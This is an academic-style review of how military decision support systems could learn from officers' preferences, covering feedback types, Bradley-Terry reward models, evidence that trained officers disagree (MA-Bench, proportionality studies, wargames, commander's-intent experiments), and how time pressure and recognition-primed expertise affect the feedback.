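# Learning from operator preferences in time-pressured military decision support

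## What military decision support systems do and how they learn from feedback

A military decision support system is software that proposes, ranks or evaluates options while a person keeps the authority to decide. It may help decide which plan a division should follow, which incoming missiles to shoot at, or which wounded soldiers to treat first. The person who uses the system, called its operator, may be a commander, a staff officer, a watch officer on a ship or a medic. Designers can fix the system's rules and scores in advance, or they can build it to learn from its operators' choices and corrections and change its recommendations accordingly.

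Learning from feedback is appealing because much of the difficulty in military choices lies in setting priorities. Sensors can't measure, for example, how many casualties an hour's delay is worth. Officers have views on this, but they disagree with one another and often have little time to express them.

### What the systems do and how long a decision takes

Staff officers in a headquarters draft several candidate plans for a mission, called courses of action, test them against what the enemy might do, compare them and recommend one to the commander. The US Army's procedure, the military decision-making process, has seven steps, from receiving the mission to issuing the order. In *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, an Army paper on planning in large-scale combat operations, Harrell (2026) estimates that a properly manned planning cell in a division can complete the process in about two days.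 Harrell adds that completing all of it every day is not realistic.

Smaller units have only hours to plan. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Military Academy at West Point that is meant to generate courses of action for small units, and sets six hours as the longest a leader at that level could wait for a result. Army doctrine asks commanders to keep a third of the available time for their own planning and leave the rest to subordinates, so an order that arrives 18 hours before an attack leaves the headquarters six. Once the fighting starts, the plan needs revising, and software can search through far more revisions than a staff can. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that generates thousands of alternatives for a mechanised battalion in mid-battle, using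 field manuals to estimate combat outcomes and rates of advance.

The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. It is a poor substitute for a scoring rule. A company commander told to "take the bridge intact by dawn so that the division can cross" can work out what to do if the planned route turns out to be mined, but not how many more casualties to accept for a dawn capture if noon would be safer. A system that ranks plans has to get that trade-off from another source.

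Crews defending ships against missiles may have only seconds to act. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) divides the work of an air-defence system into classifying targets, recognising their intent, assessing the threat they pose and allocating weapons. In *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, Nieberg (2024) reports the destroyer commander's account of responding to ballistic missiles fired by Houthi forces in the Red Sea. The crew had to establish whether a missile was inbound and within reach of the ship's weapons, then make sure nobody was on deck, all of which took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds." That leaves no time to ask operators about their preferences, so if such a system is to learn from them, it must use recorded engagements or questions put to them beforehand.

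*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) models a commander who assigns a limited number of shots to several threats in each round and then observes which threats remain. The "feedback" in the title is this observation, not officers' opinions. The commander might want to minimise the average time to clear all threats, maximise the chance of clearing them by a deadline, or maximise the number of effective shots before the deadline. When the threats are equally hard to stop, or the ship can engage only a few at a time, spreading fire evenly is optimal under all three objectives, so officers who disagreed about the objective could still agree on how to fire. When the ship has enough capacity and the threats differ in difficulty, the best allocation can depend on the objective, which a decision support system would then need to learn in addition to facts about the missiles.

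Medics repeatedly have to triage casualties, which means sorting them by urgency. *Integrating Wearable Sensor Data With an AI-Based, Protocol-Flexible Triage Platform* cites an analysis of US combat deaths from 2001 to 2011 in which 87.3% occurred before the casualty reached a medical treatment facility. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* found that responders in a simulated incident needed 10 seconds per casualty with the tool of that name and 31 seconds with a more detailed one, with nearly equal accuracy (80.3% and 79.3%). *Triage in Action* (2025) reports that military responders often use simplified methods regardless of what the formal system prescribes. Software can do part of the work. *Decision Support System Proposal for Medical Evacuations in Military Operations* describes a proposed system that monitors soldiers' vital signs, suggests a triage category for each soldier, and displays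 it to medics and, if required, to commanders.

### Kinds of feedback and what they cost the operator

Preference feedback is any signal of which option a person favours. The most direct way to get it is to ask for criteria weights, which are numbers that sum to one and represent how much each objective counts. An officer might give 0.5 to the mission, 0.3 to casualties and 0.2 to speed. The system then scores each plan on each objective, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. This is quick, and the officer can inspect the result. But choosing weights is harder than it looks, because a weight of 0.2 on speed has no meaning unless the officer knows whether the scale runs from one hour to two or from one hour to three days. The analytic hierarchy process, a standard technique, makes this easier by asking the officer to compare two criteria at a time and calculating the weights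 from the answers, which takes ten comparisons for five criteria.

Operators can also give feedback by comparing whole plans. In a pairwise comparison, the officer sees two plans and picks the better one. Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024), in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, note that comparisons are often easier to elicit than numerical scores, and that software can sometimes infer them from ordinary behaviour, as search engines do when a user clicks one link and skips its neighbours. Similarly, when an officer chooses the third plan from a list of five, the software may be able to infer, without asking, that the officer prefers it to the other four. However, each comparison carries little information, a serious plan takes time to read, and even ten plans form 45 pairs.

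A rating assigns a number or a simple "good" or "bad" to a single option. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) describes an early framework called TAMER, in which a person rates a program's behaviour while it acts, and the program fits a model of those ratings that it uses to choose its next actions. The equipment is usually simple. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) catalogues studies that use, for example, plus and minus buttons, on-screen scales and pairs of videos side by side. Live rating requires the operator's attention for as long as the program runs. The operator must also use the scale consistently, so that a 4 means the same at the end of a watch as it did at the start.

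Verbal corrections suit the way officers already talk to their staff. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, a vision paper from the US Army Research Laboratory, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) imagine an officer telling a planning system to "approach from the opposite direction to avoid being seen", setting a minimum distance, or highlighting part of a plan and saying "fix that." One such sentence can convey more than a dozen comparisons would, since it identifies the fault and often the reason. The operator then has to check that the software has interpreted it correctly. The correction also applies to the plan on the screen, so the system still has to infer whether the officer wants to avoid being seen in general or only in this case.

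Demonstrations are recorded sequences of a person's decisions. They can take no extra effort from the operator if the system logs routine work, or a great deal if someone has to stage an exercise to produce them. They don't record the reasons for the decisions. A watch officer may hold fire because the contact looks harmless or because the magazine is nearly empty, but the log shows only that the officer held fire.

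These drawbacks follow from the form of the question, but how much they affect an officer at work has to be measured. Corbett leaves the time and mental burden on tactical leaders to a planned in-person study.

### From choices to scores

To learn from choices, a system needs a rule that connects them to scores, and the rule has to allow for people who answer the same question differently on different days. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a score r, and the probability that the operator prefers A to B is

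P(A preferred to B) = exp(βr(A)) / [exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B))]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(βr(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))), so only the difference between the scores matters. Plans scoring 3 and 2 give the same probability as plans scoring 103 and 102.

The number β (beta) measures how consistently the operator picks the higher-scoring option. At β = 0 the operator chooses at random, and as β grows, the operator picks the higher-scoring option almost every time. If the scores differ by 1, the operator picks the better option 73% of the time at β = 1 and 62% of the time at β = 0.5. The label error rate is the share of comparisons in which a person picks the option that is worse by the standard the system is trying to learn. Here it is 27% at β = 1 and 38% at β = 0.5.

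The same formula can be used to infer score differences from an officer's choices. If an officer picks A in 8 of 10 comparisons, the odds in favour of A are 4 to 1, which implies a score difference of ln 4, about 1.39, at β = 1 and 2.77 at β = 0.5. The choices determine only β multiplied by the difference, so an erratic officer with a strong preference and a steady officer with a mild one can make the same choices. Telling them apart requires other evidence of consistency, such as answers to repeated questions or to pairs where one plan is plainly worse. Ten comparisons also give only a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval around 8 out of 10 runs from about 49% to 94%, which at β = 1 corresponds to score differences from roughly zero to 2.8.

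A reward model extends the method to options that nobody has compared. It is a function, fitted to preference feedback, that scores any option from its features. Suppose plan A takes a bridge four hours sooner than plan B but with two more expected casualties, and the officer picks B. If the model is a weighted sum, this choice is evidence that one casualty weighs more than two hours. Further comparisons narrow the estimate of this ratio, and the fitting procedure adjusts the weights until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. Hüllermeier and Słowiński trace the idea to Tesauro, who in 1989 trained a neural network on pairs of states with a signal for the better of the two. A single score assumes, as they also point out, that any two options are comparable and that preferences never run in a circle, so it cannot represent an officer who prefers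 A to B, B to C and C to A.

Without a reward model, someone has to set the scores by hand. Corbett's prototype uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulation and keeps to those that earn the most reward, and its rewards come from a table. Destroying the enemy squad adds 5 points and losing one's own subtracts 5; each enemy death adds 0.45 and each friendly death subtracts 0.50. With ten soldiers a side, and leaving out the small terms for movement and collisions, wiping out the enemy while losing nine of one's own scores 9.5 − 4.5, or 5 points. Running out of time without a shot fired scores zero. A squad leader might well prefer the second outcome. The table expresses the designer's preferences as much as an officer's answers would express that officer's.

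Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would explain them. The program proposes a reward function, computes how someone pursuing it would have acted, compares that with the recorded decisions and adjusts the function. Many versions use the idea behind β and assume that people usually, but not always, take the better action. However, many reward functions fit the same record. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. More realistically, a captain who fires two interceptors at each missile may put a very high value on the ship, distrust the interceptors, or be following a standing order. Each explanation fits the past engagements, but they have different implications for what the captain would want with a better interceptor or a different order.

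All of these techniques are limited because, as Hüllermeier and Słowiński argue, a decision may have no ground truth. A classifier's errors eventually come to light, since a radar contact either was a missile or was not. For a decision, they write, there is at best some hint of how well the chosen option worked, and the person who acts as teacher brings a subjective bias. A reward model can therefore perfectly predict the choices of the officers who trained it and still recommend bad plans.

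### The Army Research Laboratory's agenda

*Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), from the same US Army laboratory, gives the most explicit account of what such learning would need in a command post. It reports no experiment, but sets out a research agenda for systems that officers can instruct, correct and rate as they plan. Since officers may have minutes or days to decide, the paper proposes that these systems adapt their questions to the time available, asking for detailed criticism when time allows and for a simple choice among the plans when it does not.

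Their observation about groups matters more for a headquarters, where many people have a say. They write that most existing methods either learn from one person or treat feedback from several people as if it came from one. Suppose ten officers each compare plans A and B once, and eight choose A. If their choices are pooled, the Bradley-Terry model returns the same difference of 1.39 as it would for a single officer who chose A eight times in ten. But each of the ten may have been sure of their choice, and the two who chose B may be the only ones who have seen the ground.

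Madison and colleagues list methods for gathering feedback from crowds whose members differ in bias and reliability, but find them ill-suited to command. Many assume that all the data arrive before learning starts, some do not handle sequences of decisions, and a few require every person to answer every question, which staff working in shifts could not do. The open problems they identify include when and how to learn from conflicting feedback, how to pass on critical information that only a minority holds, and how to cope with people who are available only now and then.

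One goal in the agenda is to handle personnel rotation, the regular replacement of officers by others. A learning system could retain expertise when people leave and smooth the handover to their successors. The paper offers no procedure for this, and someone would have to choose what the system retains. It should keep what a staff has learned about a river crossing after the commander leaves, but perhaps not the commander's tolerance for casualties. A reward model fitted to past choices may hold both in the same weights. The authors expect small applications within five years and more advanced systems by 2040.

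The group's later work focuses more on the people who use these systems. In *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (command and control), Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) discuss meaningful human control, the principle that a person who presses a button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding why, does not really control the outcome. They describe a notional interface for commanders and staff, OpsVision, that would combine live data, simulated scenarios and shared displays. They also raise a problem specific to learning systems, which is that people work well with a partner whose behaviour they can predict, but a system's behaviour changes as it learns. An officer who knew in March which plans the system tended to favour may be wrong by June because colleagues have corrected it since.

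## How far officers disagree when given the same problem

If the officers who correct a learning system disagree with one another, its recommendations will depend on who happened to be on duty. Few researchers have measured how often trained officers give the same answer to the same problem, and those few asked for very different kinds of answers: a verdict on a document, a threat rating, a tolerable number of civilian deaths, an order to a company.

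### Three reasons for different answers

Suppose two officers read the same report, and one wants to attack a bridge at dawn while the other wants to wait until noon. One of them may have made an error, such as misjudging how long the artillery needs to move, and would change their answer if someone pointed it out. They may read the situation differently, with one expecting enemy reinforcements by ten o'clock and the other doubting it. Or they may expect the same things to happen but have different priorities, so that only one would accept two more casualties to gain six hours.

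A learning system should treat these cases differently. In the Bradley-Terry model, random errors lower β, the measure of consistency, and average out over enough comparisons. Officers with different priorities have different scores r for the same plan, and more comparisons will make the difference clearer. Officers who read the situation differently disagree about facts, and better intelligence might settle that disagreement. A system that mistakes a factual disagreement for a difference in priorities may infer that an officer cares little about casualties when the officer expected fewer of them.

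Experimenters can separate these three causes of disagreement with some effort. Asking officers the same question twice reveals inconsistency. Telling them what each option will lead to, or asking them what they expect, accounts for differences in how they read the problem. Changing one feature of the problem at a time shows which trade-offs they would make. None of the studies that follow uses all of these methods.

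### Agreement beyond chance

Two officers who answered at random would still agree some of the time, and they would agree often if both nearly always gave the same answer. Researchers therefore usually report kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two officers each sort 100 plans into acceptable and unacceptable, and give the same verdict on 80. If each accepts 50 plans, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If each accepts 80, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38, although they still agree on 80 plans. Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to three or more people.

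The most recent figure on disagreement among military planners comes from *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models perform mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what the problem is before drafting courses of action. Four planners with credentials in joint military education independently graded the same 190 items, taken from ten briefs written by models. For each item, they judged whether a brief met one requirement, using written conditions for passing and failing. One requirement in the benchmark is that the brief bring out the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing for a regime change that has not yet been authorised.

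The planners' Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, with pairs ranging from 0.30 to 0.60. The planners split two against two on 26 items. If they marked about 60% of the items as failing, a kappa of 0.42 means two planners gave the same verdict roughly 72% of the time on average, against 52% by chance.

This agreement is low, considering how little the planners had to decide. They judged somebody else's text against a written standard, and the benchmark's designers had already fixed how much each item counted, so differing priorities can explain little of the disagreement. Most of it must come from errors and from different readings of the briefs. At least some of it came from how the items were worded. Some items described a mistake, and "pass" meant that the brief had made it. Agreement was lower on these items because of this reversal, according to the graders' notes. An awkwardly worded feedback screen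 in a headquarters would presumably cause the same kind of error.

Disagreement among experts also makes it hard to check a machine against them. The language model that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues chose as their automatic grader had an average kappa of 0.40 with the individual planners, about the same as the planners had with one another. Adding it as a fifth grader lowered the panel's kappa only from 0.42 to 0.41. The researchers had picked the model and its instructions partly for their agreement with these same grades, so the figures somewhat overstate how well it agrees with planners. Even so, when the model disagrees with one planner, the other planners often do too, and no one can tell from the grades alone who is right.

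### Different readings of an approaching aircraft

Officers have only partial evidence when they judge whether an approaching aircraft is a threat to their warship, though in principle someone can find out later which of them were wrong. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises a series of studies of US Navy personnel who averaged three and a half years' experience in air defence at sea. The researchers identified 18 cues that these people used to judge an aircraft, though any one person typically used between 6 and 13. The most important were where the aircraft came from and whether its transponder identified it as friendly.

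The cues people used depended mainly on what they already thought the aircraft was. Those who took it for an airliner checked one set of cues against what an airliner would do, and those who took it for a military jet checked a different but overlapping set. The better the aircraft matched expectations, the lower they rated the threat. The researchers found no evidence that people reconsidered what kind of aircraft it was when something didn't match. In about 36% of such cases, people supplied an explanation that made the odd fact fit.

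Two competent officers looking at the same screen can start from different guesses and still disagree as more data come in. One who takes the aircraft for an airliner, and expects it above 20,000 feet, may explain an altitude of 10,000 feet as a diversion, while a colleague who suspected an attack from the start finds that altitude unsurprising. If one enters a threat rating of 3 and the other a 6, a learning system that receives only the ratings might classify the second officer as more cautious. It would have to query the officers to detect that they disagree about what the aircraft is.

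It is less clear how widely the officers' ratings varied. Liebhaber and Feher describe an algorithm built to imitate this process. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants and fell "within the range of human expert variability". They give no figure for that range, and the standard would be easy to meet if the experts disagreed widely. The correlation also appears to be based on only about ten aircraft, judging by its p-value of 0.022. Air defence officers told the researchers that high, medium and low were enough levels, and that a number implied more precision than the judgment had. A system that learns from ratings on a seven-point scale may therefore be fitting distinctions that the officers wouldn't defend.

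### How many civilian deaths are too many

International humanitarian law forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but it doesn't specify how much harm a given advantage justifies. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether people who ought to know how to apply this principle of proportionality would reach similar answers. They questioned legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two, and lay people. The respondents were 289 academics, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens, according to *Study Reveals*, an account from the Israel Democracy Institute, where one of the researchers works. They read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

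The researchers looked at whether lay people, experts and officers converged in their answers, responded to the features that ought to matter, and resisted bias. Unlike the lay people, the experts and officers responded well to those features, and they understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group converged to a reasonable degree.

Of all these studies, this one comes closest to isolating priorities. The respondents had the same facts, and the officers' answers moved in sensible directions when the facts changed, so misunderstanding the question is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The respondents probably differed mainly on how many civilian lives a given military gain is worth. The test is imperfect, because an officer who thinks a target matters more to the war could accept more deaths without valuing civilians any less. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers,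 described the missing quantity to the Israel Democracy Institute as a coefficient that turns military value into a permitted number of casualties. The team had hoped that experts would supply it, "but they couldn't," and a system that ranks strikes needs the same coefficient.

Random error can't be the whole explanation either. The institute reports that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Careless answers would scatter the responses within each army, but they wouldn't make one army's answers consistently lower than the other's. The gap might reflect training, experience or how each group pictured the scenarios. Whatever the cause, a system trained on one army's officers would apply that army's tolerance when used in a coalition headquarters. It is harder to say how much of the scatter within each army came from individual officers answering inconsistently,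 since none of the three criteria involves asking the same officer twice.

A philosophical follow-up, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. Amichai Cohen, who directs a national security programme at the Israel Democracy Institute, would rather examine the steps commanders take before an attack and how they investigate afterwards. This approach would suit a legal standard based on a reasonable commander's judgment, but it wouldn't produce a number for the software to use.

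### Lasting tendencies in a wargame

A wargame is another way to separate error from more settled differences, because the players decide more than once. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 national security experts, some with military backgrounds, into 48 teams that advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. The designers built the game so that no choice, including doing nothing, was best. Every team received the same priorities in the same order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalation.

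In the first move, the teams recommended when US ships should open fire and how far to trust a new AI-guided defence system. In the second, the system had fired on Chinese militia vessels and killed people, and the teams had to choose a response. The researchers classed every option as aggressive or de-escalatory. Teams that chose aggressive actions in the first move had a 94% probability of choosing aggressive actions in the second (95% confidence interval 86% to 100%), compared with 65% (50% to 78%) for teams that first chose de-escalatory ones. If the choices had mostly been random error, the first move would have predicted little about the second.

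The classification is crude, as Lamparth and colleagues partly acknowledge when they call it subjective. In the second move, even gathering foreign intelligence counts as aggressive, and only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory, so most responses will include something aggressive. We also can't tell from the game whether a hawkish team cared less about escalation or thought China would back down. Giving everyone the same ranked priorities doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a ranking doesn't specify how much risk of war a commander should run to spare one sailor a small risk of injury.

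The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether language models could stand in for the players, so they had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate the discussions within each team. The simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing all of them as strict pacifists or all of them as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the actions they chose. These models are now several generations old. The more recent model in *MA-Bench* graded briefs about as a planner would, but grading is easier to imitate than the spread of opinion in a staff. Anyone who tests a learning system on simulated officers should first check that they disagree as much as real ones do.

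### Matching a superior's intent

The studies so far treat the respondents as equals. In a unit, one officer's preferences take priority over the others', and subordinates are supposed to act on them when they cannot ask that officer. An experiment published in 2000 measured how well subordinates did this in four active-duty US Army battalions: two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry squadron.

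The battalion commanders received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. They and their staffs had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of the commander's intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write theirs and brief them back. They had heard only that the exercise was practice in writing orders.

An investigator used these orders to write two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, events prevented the companies from carrying out their specific missions, but they could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. In the second, the companies had finished their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. The intent statement gave them enough guidance in both cases. Each battalion commander said how the company commanders should respond. The company commanders then gave their own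 responses, and the battalion commander compared the two.

Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of them, or 53%. In three of the 17, the company commander had misinterpreted the information and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In another three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines." Excluding these six leaves 11 matches, or 34% of all episodes. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 20% to 52%, and the true uncertainty is greater because the episodes came from only four battalions. The company commanders had served under their superiors for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer showed no visible advantage.

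This 34% isn't comparable with the 72% for the planners in *MA-Bench*. The planners chose between pass and fail, so they would often agree by chance alone, whereas the company commanders could propose anything. The experiment also didn't measure how much the company commanders disagreed with one another. Two commanders could have given the same answer and both missed their superior's intent or, if they had different missions, given different answers that both matched it.

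All three sources of disagreement seem to have played a part. One company commander made an error by deciding to reposition a unit when there was too little time, which would have exposed its flank to the enemy on the way. Others overlooked information about enemy units, or understood a doctrinal term such as "delay" differently from their superior, and so had a different picture of what was happening or what the order required. Some wouldn't act without more information, or kept to their assigned mission when events nearby threatened the battalion's larger purpose. Their priorities may have differed, though they may also have failed to see what those events meant. The published account doesn't break down the mismatches by cause, but it reports that the unsuccessful company commanders generally made no reference to the intent statement.

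The six doubtful matches show how a system that learns from approval can go wrong. Software that logged the battalion commanders' verdicts would have recorded 17 approvals, including three for decisions that came from a misreading but happened to end well, and three for decisions that the superior hadn't wanted but was prepared to accept. Asking the company commanders for their reasons would have exposed the first three. Identifying the other three required the battalion commander to commit to an answer before seeing theirs, which few superiors have time to do in an actual operation. A system that learned only from the company commanders' decisions would be worse off, because their superiors endorsed only about half of those decisions, even with the doubtful matches included.

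### Whether training should remove the disagreement

Officers in one army attend the same schools and learn the same doctrine, so better training might seem likely to remove most of this disagreement. If it did, a learning system could treat the remaining disagreement as error and average it out.

Training removes some of this disagreement, since an officer who misunderstands "delay" can learn what it means. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed a training method now called ShadowBox. Trainees read a scenario, rank several options at each decision point and write down their reasons, then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) reports two trials of the method with US troops learning to deal with civilians without antagonising them. In a trial with 59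 marines, three hours of training improved the match with the experts' rankings by 28% compared with a control group. In the other, with 30 soldiers, one hour improved it by 21%.

These trainees learned to answer more like a particular panel, whose members don't always agree. When Hintze's experts differed, he tried to resolve the discrepancy. If he couldn't, he added a minority view to show trainees that there was more than one correct answer. The score counts only how well the rankings match, but the experts' written reasons could help show why they disagreed. An expert who noticed something the others missed has read the situation differently, while one who noticed the same things and still ranked them differently may have different priorities.

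Biggs and Anderson (2025), in *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool*, review the short battlefield problems that armed forces use to teach tactics. They note that experts may not agree on the best course of action, and that preferences such as risk tolerance, or speed versus security, can differ fundamentally between decision-makers. For novices, they recommend starting with scenarios on which experts agree and leaving the others until later. This is sensible for teaching, but a test built only from consensus scenarios will exaggerate how much officers agree, because it omits the problems on which they disagree.

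They also note that tests of this kind may be better at finding agreement on what not to do than on what to do. An example shows why this might be so. Suppose officers score plans from 0 to 1 on speed and on avoiding casualties, then combine the two scores using weights that add up to 1. Plan A scores 0.9 and 0.4, plan B scores 0.5 and 0.7, and plan C scores 0.4 and 0.3. Every officer rejects C, whatever their weights, because it is worse than A and B on both measures. An officer prefers A to B if the weight on speed is above 3/7, or about 0.43. An officer who gives speed a weight of 0.45 picks A and one who gives it 0.40 picks B, though their priorities are almost the same and each scores the rejected plan no more than 0.02 lower.

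Doctrine can teach both officers to recognise C as a bad plan, but to make them agree on A or B it would have to prescribe the weight on speed to within a few hundredths for every mission. The evidence mostly supports this reply to the objection. The officers in the proportionality study understood the principle and still didn't agree. In the battalions, company commanders misjudged what their commander wanted even when they had a written statement of it, though better training might well have helped them.

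Calling a disagreement a close case can also hide a serious conflict. If one officer gives speed a weight of 0.2 and another gives it 0.7, they also split over A and B, but the first thinks A is worse by 0.16 and the second thinks B is worse by 0.19. The disagreement about civilian deaths may be of this kind. A record of which plan each officer chose would look the same whether their weights were close or far apart. To distinguish the two cases, a learning system would need to have officers rate how much better their chosen plan is, or show them more pairs in which one plan gives up progressively more speed to save lives and record where each officer switches.

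## What stress and time pressure do to judgments and feedback

Rating plans and working through long series of pairs suit officers who have plenty of time. Many of the decisions worth learning from take seconds or minutes, and the people making them may be tired, frightened or overloaded. Time pressure could make their answers noisier, so a learning system would need more of them. It could also bias the answers, which more data wouldn't correct.

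### The Navy's stress programme

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for an attacking aircraft, killing everyone aboard. The year before, the commander of the USS Stark had made the opposite mistake, holding fire on an aircraft that then attacked his ship and killed members of his crew. A congressional investigation suggested that emotional stress had contributed to the Vincennes incident, and the Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme.

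Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, describe the mistakes that experienced teams made in simulated missions near a coast. Some look like random slips, such as confusing track 7003 with track 7033, remembering a descending aircraft as climbing, or mistaking which aircraft they had already warned. Other mistakes reflected biases. People kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of later information, or judged an aircraft by old intelligence and by what similar aircraft had done. Time pressure and ambiguous information made these biases worse.

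A log of such engagements would contain both kinds of mistake, unlabeled, so a system that learned from it could treat a mixed-up track as evidence that the operator was indifferent to civilian aircraft.

The programme also built a prototype display to reduce how much the officers had to remember. Eight expert teams each played two scenarios with their usual equipment and two with the prototype added. With the prototype, they spent less time asking one another what was going on, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. All four scenarios were time-compressed, so the trial shows that a better display helps hurried officers, but not how they would have judged the same contacts with more time.

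### Experts who never compare options

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) rejects systems that weigh and score options for ship defence, because officers have no time to assign weights and rate every option, and because experienced people rarely decide that way. The designers relied instead on a theory that began with research on firefighters.

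Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. The officers made about 78% of these decisions in less than a minute. They compared options in only 18 cases, eight of them during one fire at an oil pumping station, which lasted almost a week and left time for group discussion. In 127 cases, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and did what usually works.

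The researchers called this recognition-primed decision-making. An expert who recognises a situation knows what to expect, which cues to watch, which goals are realistic and what people typically do. If something doesn't fit, the expert reassesses. One officer ordered his crew out of a burning house because it was strangely hot and quiet, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. He hadn't suspected that the fire was in the basement, and he credited a sixth sense. When there is time, the expert imagines carrying out the typical action, repairs any flaws and considers the next most typical action only if the first can't be made to work, so the search ends at the first workable option.

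Naval officers seem to decide much the same way. Morrison and colleagues report that command teams chose 94% of their actions by recognising which tactic applied under the rules of engagement. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, cites a study of real incidents on Aegis air-defence cruisers, where officers compared options less than 5% of the time.

An expert answering a pairwise question may therefore be comparing the two options for the first time. When Klein and colleagues asked the fire officers what else they could have done, most couldn't think of anything. The interviewers then asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes had to suggest an alternative themselves. An officer can still say which of two such options is better, but has to work it out on the spot, and the answer may depend on how the alternative is described.

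Recorded choices are also weaker evidence of preference than they seem. An officer who picks the third of five listed plans has preferred it to the other four only if the officer read them all. If the officer read down the list and stopped at the first workable plan, the choice shows only that the first two were unacceptable and the third was good enough. The system should not mark down the fourth and fifth plans, which the officer never read. Asking officers whether a plan is workable, what might go wrong with it and how to fix it would be closer to how experts decide.

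The interviews may be unreliable for decisions that took less than a minute, because the officers were relying on memory and four of the incidents were more than five years old. The researchers also didn't formally check whether two people would classify the same decision alike. But they probably didn't lead the officers towards recognition, because they first probed for deliberate comparisons and looked for other explanations only when they found none.

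Klein also reports a more direct test, in which 16 skilled chess players thought aloud about four positions. Grandmasters had rated 20 of the 124 legal moves (16%) as worth playing. Of the 64 moves the players thought of first, 41 (64%) were moves the grandmasters had rated this way. Experience produces good first ideas, but the grandmasters had not rated more than a third of these first moves as worth playing, so a system shouldn't treat an expert's first option as the right answer.

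Klein accepts that comparing options makes sense when people have ample time, must justify their choice, or need to settle a conflict between colleagues with different priorities. A division staff with two days to plan meets all three, so pairwise questions should work better there than in a ship's operations room.

### Response time as a sign of preference strength

A system can also learn from how long an operator takes to choose. People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the two are close. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. If d is the difference between the options' scores and a is the height of the threshold, then

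P(better option chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ad))

average decision time = (a/d) × tanh(ad)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Time is in arbitrary units and excludes reading the question. The first equation is the Bradley-Terry formula with β equal to 2a, so an operator's consistency depends on caution, meaning how much evidence the operator wants before deciding.

With a threshold of 1, a person picks the better option 98.2% of the time when d is 2 and 99.8% when d is 3. Telling these two values of d apart from choices alone would take hundreds of comparisons. But the average decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.33, which is much easier to detect. Li and colleagues fitted the model to people in three existing datasets and simulated an algorithm that had limited time to find each person's favourite option. Using response times consistently reduced the algorithm's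 errors. They helped most when preferences were strong and added little when the options were close.

Later work strengthens the theory. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that when scores are weighted sums, the error from learning on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the scores, but only polynomially when response times are added. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a system cannot adapt to every new person's preferences from examples of choices alone, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. Both results depend on the diffusion model, and the 2026 paper assumes everyone has the same threshold.

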